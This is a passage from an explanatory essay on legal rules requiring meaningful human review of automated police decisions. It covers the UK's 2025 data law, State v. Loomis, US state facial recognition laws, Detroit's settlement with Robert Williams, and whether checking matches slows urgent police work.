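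However, the new law is clearer than the old one about an officer who only clicks "confirm". A decision now counts as solely automated unless there is "meaningful human involvement". The ICO has published draft guidance on the same phrase in the general data protection law. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the guidance says that token oversight is not enough and that the reviewer should have real authority, understand the output and be able to override it. If courts apply the same test to police, an arrest that an officer approved only by clicking "confirm" would be solely automated. If it was based on a face match, it would also fall under the remaining ban, because a face match uses biometric data.

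Ministers can change what counts as meaningful involvement without a new Act, by making regulations that Parliament has to approve. A future minister could therefore decide that a click is enough. Campaigners quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK data reforms become law* object to how much power the Act gives ministers. The article also reports that police no longer have to log their reasons for looking at someone's data, which will presumably make it harder to trace how a mistake began.

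The Act requires much less human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence the result. The officer who clicked without looking had that opportunity, so the rule would not apply to his decision.

The government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, presents the reforms as a way to simplify the rules and help police tackle crime. The reforms may change little in policing soon, because solely automated decisions against people are rare in law enforcement, according to the ICO's older guidance, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*. That rarity is reassuring only if people properly review the other decisions, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful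 human involvement inconsistently.

### A prison sentence and a secret formula

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 11 or Article 22. People there rely on the Constitution, state laws, court settlements and agencies' internal rules.

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin police connected Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its formula secret.

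The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the answers entered into the tool, which would protect him against a false record but not against a bad formula. The court also ruled that judges may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn judges, among other things, that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups, not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minorities.

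The Loomis ruling applies even when a human judge signs the sentence. It forbids judges from simply adopting the risk score, but an appeal court has little means of finding out whether a judge did so. Almost any file contains something that could justify a prison term, and a judge who has seen the score can look for it afterwards. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, the tool that produced the score, and nobody could test that claim. The ruling binds only Wisconsin courts.

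### Ten states and the word "sole"

Jones counts 13 states with laws on police use of facial recognition, and 10 that bar police from treating a match as the sole basis for probable cause. The court in Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit derived much the same rule from the Constitution. Congress has passed no law on facial recognition in federal investigations.

These laws would protect a suspect when the officer has only confirmed the match, since confirming a match adds no evidence. But the officer could satisfy most of them by adding almost any other evidence. Jones quotes a policy specialist's warning that a match could still be the "primary, even overwhelming basis for an arrest". Detectives also have to follow the law. Kentucky, one of the ten states, requires a second examiner to confirm a match, yet Osorio was arrested on a warrant that allegedly rested on one detective's comparison.

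Virginia goes further and bars the match from the warrant application, though a defendant may use a match as evidence of innocence. Jones thinks this protects defendants strongly but hampers police too much. It could also harm defendants like Robert Dillon, because a judge might see a lineup without the software match that preceded it and mistake the lineup for independent evidence.

Some states regulate how people review a machine's output. In Utah, one employee compares the photographs by eye, and the match may be reported only if a second trained employee agrees that it is probable. Jones asks whether the second employee forms an independent opinion or just checks the first one's. Montana requires "meaningful human review" before an adverse final decision but does not define the phrase, while Colorado's definition refers to the reviewer's authority to change the decision.

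Jones would require police to get a warrant before running any search, as Montana already does for serious crimes. This would discourage casual searches and create a record of them. It would have done little for Dillon, because a judge would surely have allowed a search for a man who had tried to lead a child away. The mistakes in his case came after the search, once the police had a name.

Detroit's rules deal with that later stage. In January 2020, police there arrested Robert Williams in front of his family over a shop theft and held him overnight. When he held the pictures from the shop's camera next to his face, an officer said the computer must have got it wrong. The witness who had picked him from a photo lineup had seen the theft only on the footage.

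In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to follow rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a lineup. They also need independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before showing that person's photograph to a witness. Most "sole basis" laws still allow an arrest based on a match and a lineup, and the settlement closes that gap only in Detroit. The city also agreed to review its cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant, a rare example of an agency looking for other victims of the same fault.

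In April 2025, the White House's budget office issued instructions to federal agencies on "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test the system, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. But senior officials can waive these requirements, and the instructions don't give a wrongly arrested person a right to sue. They also don't cover state and local police, who made nearly all the arrests described here.

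### Do strict duties slow down urgent police work?

A strict duty to check before acting is justified because nobody can undo a night in jail, and because without a clear duty each office can assume that another has checked, as happened with Dillon. Police reply that some cases cannot wait. If a camera identifies a kidnapper leaving a station with a child, officers can't spend an hour finding two trained examiners, and a small force may not have two on duty at night.

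This is a good reason for an emergency exception, which several laws already have. Montana lets police search first in an emergency that threatens someone, as long as they get a warrant within 24 hours. Massachusetts has an exception for immediate danger of death or serious injury. Belgian law gives the passenger information unit 24 hours to validate a hit, so individual review can be done within a deadline.

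However, urgency explains very few of the wrongful arrests from face matches. Police arrested Osorio more than four months after the bank incident, Dillon almost ten months after the restaurant incident, and Williams about 15 months after the theft. An exception for real emergencies would not have covered any of these arrests.

The cost of checking also seems modest. If two examiners had each spent half an hour on every one of New York's 2,510 possible matches from 2019, the work would have taken

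2,510 × 2 × 0.5 = 2,510 hours,

or about a year and a half of one person's working time, in the largest police department in the country. (The half hour is a guess, and a difficult image could take longer.)

The objection is stronger for alerts that arrive while the suspect is in front of an officer, such as a hit on a stolen car. Even then, the police can often stop the car at once and keep the driver there while somebody checks the record, delaying only the arrest. When the clerk in Dale County looked for Bennie Herring's warrant, she found the mistake and called back within 15 minutes.
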